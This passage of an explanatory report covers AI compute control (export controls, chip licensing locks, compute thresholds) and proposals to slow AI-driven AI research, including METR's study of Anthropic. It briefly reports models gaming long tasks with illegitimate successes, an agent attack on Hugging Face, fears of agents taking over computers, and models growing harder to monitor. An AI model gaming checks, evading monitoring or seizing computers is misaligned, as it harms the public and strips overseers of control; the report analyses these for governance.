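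Growth has probably sped up since. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, though that estimate rests on only ten record-holders. The largest site is now Colossus 2, with capacity equal to about 1.1 million H100s, a 2022 Nvidia chip that specialists use as a unit of measurement. Epoch AI projects that Meta and OpenAI will each have a site of about a million by November 2026, but these figures are too close to rank the sites with confidence. It expects no site to be clearly larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

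A different site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the largest power capacity. Its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

### Who owns the chips

In Pilz and colleagues' dataset of AI supercomputers, the share of computing power owned by companies rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities, which had built most of the early machines, fell to about 15%. The United States hosted about 75% of the total in 2025 and China about 15%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so these shares are approximate, but the shift towards companies is too large to be an accident of the sample.

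China's share is even smaller in a broader count of chips by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computers they rent abroad. According to Epoch AI, Google alone owned about 25%, and Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

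The companies that make the best-known models often don't own the computers they use. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic also rents Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI, a competitor. The owner of the computers could therefore cut off a frontier developer. Nobody has shown that an owner would do this for safety reasons, and it would lose a very large customer.

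### From chip-making machines to data centres

An AI chip passes through very few hands before it reaches a data centre. This gives governments several places to step in, but they can do different things at each.

| Step | Main companies | Who can refuse | What they can count | Who can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print chips | ASML | ASML, Dutch government | Machines sold | Nobody, once the chips exist |
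| Factories | TSMC | TSMC, Taiwanese and US governments | Chips made | Nobody, once the chips exist |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | Designers, US government | Chips sold and their buyers | Designers, if they build in a lock |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others | Owners, planners, grid operators | Chips, power use and customers | Owners |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has never let it sell its best machines to China. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most AI chips. Refusing to sell a machine or fill a factory order is a powerful but slow form of control, because it limits the chips that will exist in a few years but doesn't stop the ones already running.

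AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, which few companies make. Epoch AI thinks the supply of this memory is the main limit on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's own supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Data centres are the best place to count chips and the only place where someone can already turn them off. Large sites are also visible from outside. Epoch AI estimates their size from satellite images, building permits and outdoor cooling equipment, so a foreign government could do the same without the owner's help. But in March 2026 Epoch AI's list covered only about 26% of the world's AI compute, and the rest was in places it had not found or had not tried to find.

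The Top500, the traditional ranking of supercomputers, is little help here because it leaves out most of the computers that train AI. It relies on owners to enter their machines and ranks them on scientific calculation. A Chinese machine called LineShine has led the list since June 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026).

### Thresholds and caps

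Lawmakers use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, because they can set a threshold before anyone knows what a model can do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, both set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Both states require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

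None of these laws limits how large a model may be. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes that governments set such a limit. He heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, and he wants to stop companies from building AI that exceeds human abilities and acts on its own. His plan would cap the total compute behind any model's output, including its training, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and the speed at which a model runs at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report their compute once it reached 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

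When Aguirre proposed the cap on total compute in March 2025, no existing model had used that much. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves about 40% of the rated speed. If SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 2 for one training run, it would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days and reach Aguirre's cap in about 26 days. The cap on speed is meant to prevent models from thinking and acting too fast for people to follow, a danger that worried Wiener in 1960.

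Aguirre would enforce the caps partly through the chips. Phones already contain hardware that lets their makers lock them remotely after a theft. AI chips with similar hardware could be built to connect to no more than a set number of other chips, or to run only while they kept receiving licences. If each licence covered only a small amount of computing, withholding the next one would turn the model off.

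Such a chip could also prove roughly where it is. A station sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to travel there and back. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but could not make it seem closer.

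This would answer part of the objection that chips are harder to inspect than uranium. It wouldn't cover the millions of chips already in use that lack the necessary software or hardware, and an attacker with years of physical access to a chip might defeat its lock. Aguirre also accepts that the plan would need at least the United States and China to decide, each for its own reasons, not to build superhuman AI. The caps would then help them check on each other.

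### Export controls on chips for China

Export controls are the most tested way to control compute. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 to slow Chinese military and AI development. In January 2026 it began to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200, which is less advanced than Nvidia's best chips. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) limits shipments of such a chip to half the number sold for use in the United States and requires buyers to screen remote users.

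Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related products in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, had not let them in (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026)). If each H200 is counted as one H100, which computes about as fast, that stock equals more than half of the AI compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's figures. An importing government's refusal can therefore matter as much as an exporting government's.

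Chinese companies could also rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. The US government issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because American officials think chips sent there are likely to end up elsewhere. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

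Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that banned B300 chips have more recently turned up in a data centre that China Telecom uses. Researchers have also found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models which suggest the developers trained them on banned chips (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*).

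Controls that leak 100,000 chips let through only about 0.5% of the world's total, but that many H100s in one place could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. A leak of this size is tolerable if the aim is to keep a country behind, but not if it is to stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

Supporters of the controls have good evidence that the controls reduce China's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that three million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Huawei's chips also need more electricity for the same amount of computing. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing capacity equal to about 81,000 H100s and a power capacity of 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as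 much computing from each megawatt.

The controls have not stopped Chinese developers from producing strong models, however, and they give those developers a reason to make do with less compute. They are also meant to preserve an American lead rather than to keep AI under human control in general, and they do not slow the companies that own most of the world's chips.

### Texas and the electricity grid

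People can also restrict AI computing through ordinary local politics. A data centre needs land, water, permits and, most importantly, electricity, and somebody can refuse each of these. Texas has paused approvals for data centres that want to connect to its grid. A 2025 state law also lets the grid operator cut off large new users in an emergency. Officials can use such powers without understanding AI or predicting what a model will do, because they only have to decide whether the grid can handle the load.

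Voters have some influence over data centres that they lack over model design. Satariano and colleagues described protests in many American communities about electricity prices, water and the environment, and expected data centres to be a major issue in the November 2026 elections.

But a state that refuses a data centre may only send it to another state. Companies can also generate their own power. SpaceXAI ran gas turbines at its site without permits, and after a lawsuit it promised to remove them over a year while it built its own 1.2-gigawatt power station, according to Tom's Hardware. The neighbours won a change in the company's power supply, but the computers kept running. Such a pause can still delay a project by months or years, which shows that the growth of AI computing is subject to some political control.

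### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. That is close to a threefold improvement each year, with an estimated range from slightly under twofold to slightly over fivefold.

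Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year. The time until it falls below a threshold is

years = log(compute needed today ÷ threshold) ÷ log *r*.

A capability that initially requires 10²⁶ FLOP falls below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP once the compute it needs has dropped tenfold. This takes about two years if efficiency improves threefold a year, and about 15 months if it improves sixfold a year, which is slightly faster than Ho's range.

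| Yearly improvement | Time to fall tenfold | Time to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

Aguirre cites the 2.5-fold rate, which comes from image recognition, and says a compute limit would not stay useful for long if the most capable models improved as fast. He also cites an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, a $100 million training run would cost about $5 million after two years, which many more companies and some criminals could afford.

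These rates may overstate what small developers gain. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the past improvement appeared only in large training runs, so developers with little compute would have benefited less. Legislators can also lower a threshold as algorithms improve, though each reduction extends the rules to more developers, many of them with harmless models. The EU is partly protected from this problem because the European Commission can apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model risky enough.

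A compute threshold is still quite a good way to identify the newest and most capable models, because their developers combine better algorithms with more compute. It is a much less effective way to contain a capability that already exists.

### Models that people can download

The limits are even weaker once a developer releases an open-weight model, publishing the numbers that make up the model so anyone can download and run it. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. A 2024 estimate was about a year. The lag differs between tasks, and good scores on public tests may make an open-weight model look closer to the best models than it is in use. If the lag is anywhere near three months, a rule that binds only the leading companies gains very little time.

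Running a model takes far less compute than training it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations (FLOP) per number in the model per token, or word or part of a word, of training text. Running the model takes about two per number for each token it reads or writes. A model with 200 billion numbers that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would need about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a page or two, so the compute used to train it could produce about 250 billion such answers. One server with eight H100s could hold the whole model, and satellites could not detect a single server.

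Compute still limits how widely someone can use a stolen or downloaded model. Running thousands of agents for days, as OpenAI did in July, takes many chips, and the newest models often do better when they use more compute on each answer. A cloud company that knows its customers could notice and refuse such work. But a small group that needs only a few copies of a model can avoid the cloud.

### Who would hold the keys

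A system that can switch off dangerous AI could also be used to switch off the computers of a rival company, a foreign hospital or a political opponent. Aguirre says that government control over chips would look "a lot like a nationalization of computation", though he prefers it to governments taking over the most powerful AI itself. He adds that, by default, the company that sells the chips would have the power to license them.

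How export decisions are made today gives some reason for concern. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that the official in charge of American export controls had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. If that is true, one office could, without public debate, change how much computing power another country gets.

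Nvidia objects to remote locks on security grounds. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a kill switch in a chip would be a gift to hackers and hostile powers. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but the risk is real, because a thief who stole the key to a licensing system might stop millions of AI chips. Foreign buyers have the same fear. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia that summer to ask whether chips it sold there contained back doors, which Nvidia denied.

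Supporters of shared verification reply that no single government or company needs to hold the key. Aguirre suggests that a chip could require signed permission from several parties, such as three out of five governments. No government could then license a forbidden training run or shut down everybody else's chips alone. If *N* of *M* parties must agree, it takes *M* − *N* + 1 refusals to block a licence. Under a three-of-five rule, that means three refusals. If all five must agree, each has a veto, and if one approval is enough, each can license its own training runs.

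The choice of *N* therefore repeats the argument over vetoes in the Baruch Plan. Shared keys would protect countries from one another much better than they would protect citizens from their governments, because all five might agree to cut off the same dissidents. Requiring licences only for very large groups of chips would reduce that danger, and so would having chips report only how much they compute, not what they compute. Most people would then not need permission, but the size threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved, so the licences would reach more and more ordinary users.

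### How much time compute limits can buy

A small number of companies and governments can withhold, count or switch off AI chips. The American government has the most power because the largest owners and designers of these chips are American, but it depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make them. Most other countries can refuse a data centre on their own land but can do little else. Their citizens can vote and protest, but they can't easily do without services that run on chips abroad.

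The capacity of the largest computing site doubles about every seven months, while lawmakers take years to pass rules. The EU took about three and a half years to propose and adopt its AI Act. The US rule on renting chips came four years after its controls on buying them, though the government could refuse individual sales much sooner.

No one has yet had to use control of chips to end an AI emergency. The closest thing to a success is China's small share of the world's compute after three years of export controls, though some restricted chips still reached China. But the means of controlling chips already exist, unlike the means of international nuclear inspection in 1946, and they work best on the very large training runs that worry people most.

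The caps will soon become less effective. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a capability that needs ten times Aguirre's cap today would fit under it in about two years. Aguirre presents the caps as a way to gain time for regulation based on what a model can do. They would gain more time if governments set them before companies had trained the models that the caps are meant to prevent.

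## AI systems that help build AI, and proposals to slow them

AI systems now help researchers find more efficient algorithms, which would undermine a cap on compute within a few years. If each new system is better at this work than the last, progress could speed up while lawmakers are still discussing how to slow it. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and the head of Anthropic each published proposals for limits.

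### How the loop works

AI companies improve their models through a repeated cycle of research. Someone has an idea, such as a better way to filter the text a model learns from. Engineers write code to try it, run an experiment on a small model and read the results. The company then combines the ideas that worked in a large training run, tests the resulting model, and starts again.

AI development becomes a feedback loop when researchers use each new model in the next round of research. A model that writes good code shortens the engineering work, and one that can plan experiments may shorten the search for ideas. If this produces a better model sooner, the following round goes even faster.

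Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing recursive self-improvement as a range. Amodei thinks people too often treat it as something that either happens or doesn't. At one end of the range, AI models write code for filtering data or make chips calculate more efficiently, as they have for years. At the other end is "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without any person taking part in the process or understanding it. Amodei says AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company would be unwise to try it.

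### Code, research and task length

Anthropic has published figures about its own use of AI, but it measured them itself. Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Neither figure shows how much faster the research goes, because engineers using AI may produce code they would not previously have thought worth writing.

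Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer the speed of research from the amount of code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code, then making coding instant would only double their research and the code it needs. An eightfold increase in code suggests that they have found other uses for it, unless they are wasting it. Kwa concluded that coding agents probably make each Anthropic researcher more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree. A commenter objected that teams can now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

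In September Anthropic published a more direct measure, saying that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, 2026). People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact number.

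The best-known outside measure is METR's time horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. The best public models had a horizon of about 12 hours in February and March 2026, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 61 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR earlier estimated that horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year. A forum post about its January 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the newer rate at tenfold a year.

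A 50% success rate is too low for work that nobody checks. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was only about an hour and a half. A project that needed ten such tasks to all succeed would succeed about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). METR also found that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

METR has few very long tasks to test models on, so its estimates become unreliable as models improve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the upper estimate for that model was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. METR now considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

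### METR's investigation of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of its staff. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes much of METR's report. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprising if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate of improvement had risen 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

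METR was confident that the company's acceleration did not come from expanding its training compute faster. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People still ran the research, mostly with AI as an assistant, but METR saw some signs that AI would soon do more of it alone.

Anthropic had published lower figures a few weeks earlier. Its September report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and its report on Haiku 5.5 estimated about 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. People outside the company therefore learn about an acceleration only after it has begun, unless the company gives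 someone access.

The doubling is uncertain because Anthropic's index covers tasks that a computer can mark, and progress on messier work may be slower. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster than it is. In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey to assess this risk.

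Outsiders also can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This worry is reasonable, but withholding the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR had compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and said the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

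### Why people slow the loop down

Suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast as people did, and people do the other 20% at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days would take 8 days of AI work and 20 days of human work. That is 28 days in all, or about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI finished its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, which is five times as fast.

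If people still do a share *h* of the original work and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *s*).

| Share of the work people still do | Speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 100 |

AI may speed up only part of a company's work, which could explain how staff can feel 12 times as productive when the company has only doubled its pace. The company's pace would double if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the other 45% took as long as before. Some of that 45% could be waiting for experiments to finish rather than human work.

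The formula also shows why a company in a race would want to take people out of the process. Cutting their share from 20% to 5% almost doubles the speed, even if the AI gets no better. But people do much of their checking in that 20%, when they read results and decide what to train next.

Other bottlenecks could slow the loop even without people. The forum post *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists several, including the difficulty of finding new ideas after the easy ones, the time it takes to retrain models and the cost of experiments. It treats none of them as decisive, and suggests that software might improve about ten times as fast once AI could do all the research. METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it is not confident, and its view changed several times during the investigation.

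Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose a 10% improvement helps researchers find another 5%, which helps them find another 2.5%, and so on. The improvements add up to 20% and then effectively stop. If each improvement instead led to another at least as large, they would continue until a needed resource ran out.

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss this question in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, listed among METR's notes for July 2026. A doubled pace at Anthropic does not settle it, because a very good tool could double the pace once, whereas a self-sustaining loop would have to keep increasing it.

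### From a global pause to a waiting period

The idea of limiting the speed of AI development is several years old. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), about AI that far exceeds human abilities, suggested that developers might agree to limit how much the most capable systems improved each year.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a way for countries to coordinate a slowdown or pause, loosely based on the treaties that limited intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It said the leading developers would all have to take part and be able to show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

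Employees of AI companies then published a letter on pacing AI development in July. Amodei linked to it in September, when he called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he thought could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents might be able to take over computers across the internet.

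Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were not capable enough as agents, or at deceiving people, for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later models. He believes researchers can learn this from current models, and that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. Under his three-step plan, companies would admit independent evaluators, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the pace of AI development, and their governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

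On 30 November he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for American legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
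3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees, as supervisors sometimes do in banks.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could make the wait longer.
5. The government could block the training or use of a model that passed set levels of capability if safety and security had not kept up.

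The rules on internal use matter most for AI that helps build AI, because a company can use a model for research without ever selling it. A law that applied only at release would not cover the unreleased models that METR found at Anthropic.

Amodei also said Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days before using any new frontier-advancing model in research on making later models more capable, though staff could use it for safety work immediately. The company had also chosen to move the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if the work was not good enough by January.

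### How much a wait could slow progress

Suppose a company takes 120 days to produce each new model and must then wait before starting work on the next one. A 14-day wait makes each cycle 134 days long, so the company completes about 10% fewer cycles a year. A 60-day wait cuts the number of cycles by 33%, and a 90-day wait cuts it by 43%. The percentage cut is the wait divided by the full cycle, including the wait.

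| Time between models without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 10% slower | 33% slower | 43% slower |
| 60 days | 19% slower | 50% slower | 60% slower |
| 30 days | 32% slower | 67% slower | 75% slower |

The best argument for a fixed waiting period is that it has more effect as the loop gets faster. It would slow a company only a little today, but much more if AI began to produce a new generation every month. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. Like a trading halt, the wait would also take effect without anyone having to recognise the danger first.

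These figures are close to the most a wait could achieve, because researchers could still use the previous model and prepare the next training run in the meantime. Companies might also avoid some waits by improving a model in small steps and claiming that none of them was significant. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so the assumed 120-day cycle may be too long. But their development may have overlapped, in which case each wait would delay only part of the work.

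Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used a computer model to estimate the effects. He assumed the wait started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement.

| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

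These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they depend on the AI Futures Project's assumptions about how AI research works. If the project expects only a few more generations of models before full automation, the total delay includes only a few waits. Lifland also estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continued, though he thought this figure was slightly too low. The delay may still have been worthwhile for the security work.

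### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, rather than on how fast AI improves. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people could not understand it. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve.

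Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The test for the first would be how well its models can be monitored, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of this kind on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

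The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and, at each point, gives every possible next word or part of a word a probability. If it gave the ones that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives the right word a 25% chance every time has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it a 50% chance every time has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

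OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has decided to publish its progress. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, and it would let rivals compare models without revealing how they built them. But the result depends on the text, so the companies would have to agree on passages that none of their models had seen in training. They would also have to divide the text into words and parts of words in the same way.

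Perplexity is also a poor measure of how a model behaves as an agent. Much of the danger in the Hugging Face attack came from training that made OpenAI's research model extremely persistent, and such training does not necessarily make a model better at predicting text. OpenAI accepts that developers would also need other tests.

A limit set relative to human ability is even harder to define using perplexity. Language models already predict text better than people do, yet people still understand many things that models get wrong. A model could therefore have much better perplexity than people and still be within their control, and nobody knows at what perplexity people could no longer follow a system.

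Altman and Brockman set no figure for a limit and did not say who would enforce it. Altman called it "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, and said the details would matter a lot. The clearest commitment in the proposal is that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. To keep that commitment, OpenAI would have to recognise that it was about to give up control before it did so.

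### Too weak, or too much power for the regulator

Lifland supports the first three of Amodei's principles and likes the idea of waiting periods, but thinks the plan falls far short. He thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States cannot slow down for that long alone because its lead over China is much shorter. He wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the government seeks an international agreement. If China refused, he would have them resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. He would also rather limit the compute companies use for AI research than try to judge whether each model is safe enough.

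Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that companies can build AI safely, that its benefits are large, and that authoritarian states must not develop it first. thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts the first claim without arguing for it. The criticism is fair, since the right length of the delay depends mostly on how hard the safety problem is. A wait of a few months per model would help substantially if researchers need one more year to solve it, but would hardly matter if they need ten.

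Others doubt that Anthropic's own measures mean much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for the training run or will see when the run starts. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. The company had already mentioned the delay on 26 October in the documents for its stock market listing, where it described safety work as a business risk. Meanwhile, it released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

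The listing documents are some evidence that the delay was real, as Tech Trenches accepts, because a company can face legal action for misleading investors. They don't show that the delay was large or that the 14-day rule works. Embedded evaluators could check both, but thezvi reports that companies have so far given them less access than employees, partly to protect trade secrets.

*Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an article on the conservative site Hot Air, suggests that Amodei wants rules that would put organisations close to Anthropic in charge of its competitors. The AI safety field is small, and many of its members know one another or share donors. METR says it takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. A law could deal with much of this by having the government choose evaluators and barring those with financial ties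 to a developer. A conflict of interest is a good reason for such rules, but it does not reduce the underlying danger.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, raises a more difficult objection. According to Freedom Bunker, he says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could stop it. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to shape the rules and keep out new competitors. Licences for chips carry the same danger. Amodei answers that officials should have to follow a defined process before blocking a model. That would prevent some secret or arbitrary decisions, but Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is so poor. He would still rather the government made those judgements than the companies, which would be judging their own products.

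### The effect on the race with China

Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so they could lose the lead by slowing down. If a 60-day wait cut the American pace by a third and Chinese developers kept to the old American pace, the lead would shrink by four months a year and disappear in 18 to 36 months. With a 90-day wait, it would last about 14 to 28 months.

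This is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because Chinese developers learn from American models and might slow down too if those models improved more slowly. The calculation also assumes the largest possible loss from waiting. But it shows that a country acting alone could sustain a wait for only a few years unless it also slowed its rival.

Amodei wants to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This would protect the American lead but might make an agreement harder. China's state-run Global Times had already described his September plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

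Not all American companies are slowing down either. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Its chief executive for AI, Demis Hassabis, had expressed support for Amodei's September essay, as had Altman and Elon Musk.

### What governments have agreed to

President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown in September. On 29 September he and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Amodei welcomed it, but warned that even one company breaking its promises could endanger the public.

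The United States and China agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but it would not slow anyone's research. A limit on training would require inspections that neither side has accepted.

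American states have gone further than the federal government, mainly by requiring companies to publish information. Anthropic supported California's law, New York's RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois. By June, Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework in which the largest developers would report on their risks at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. The framework would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

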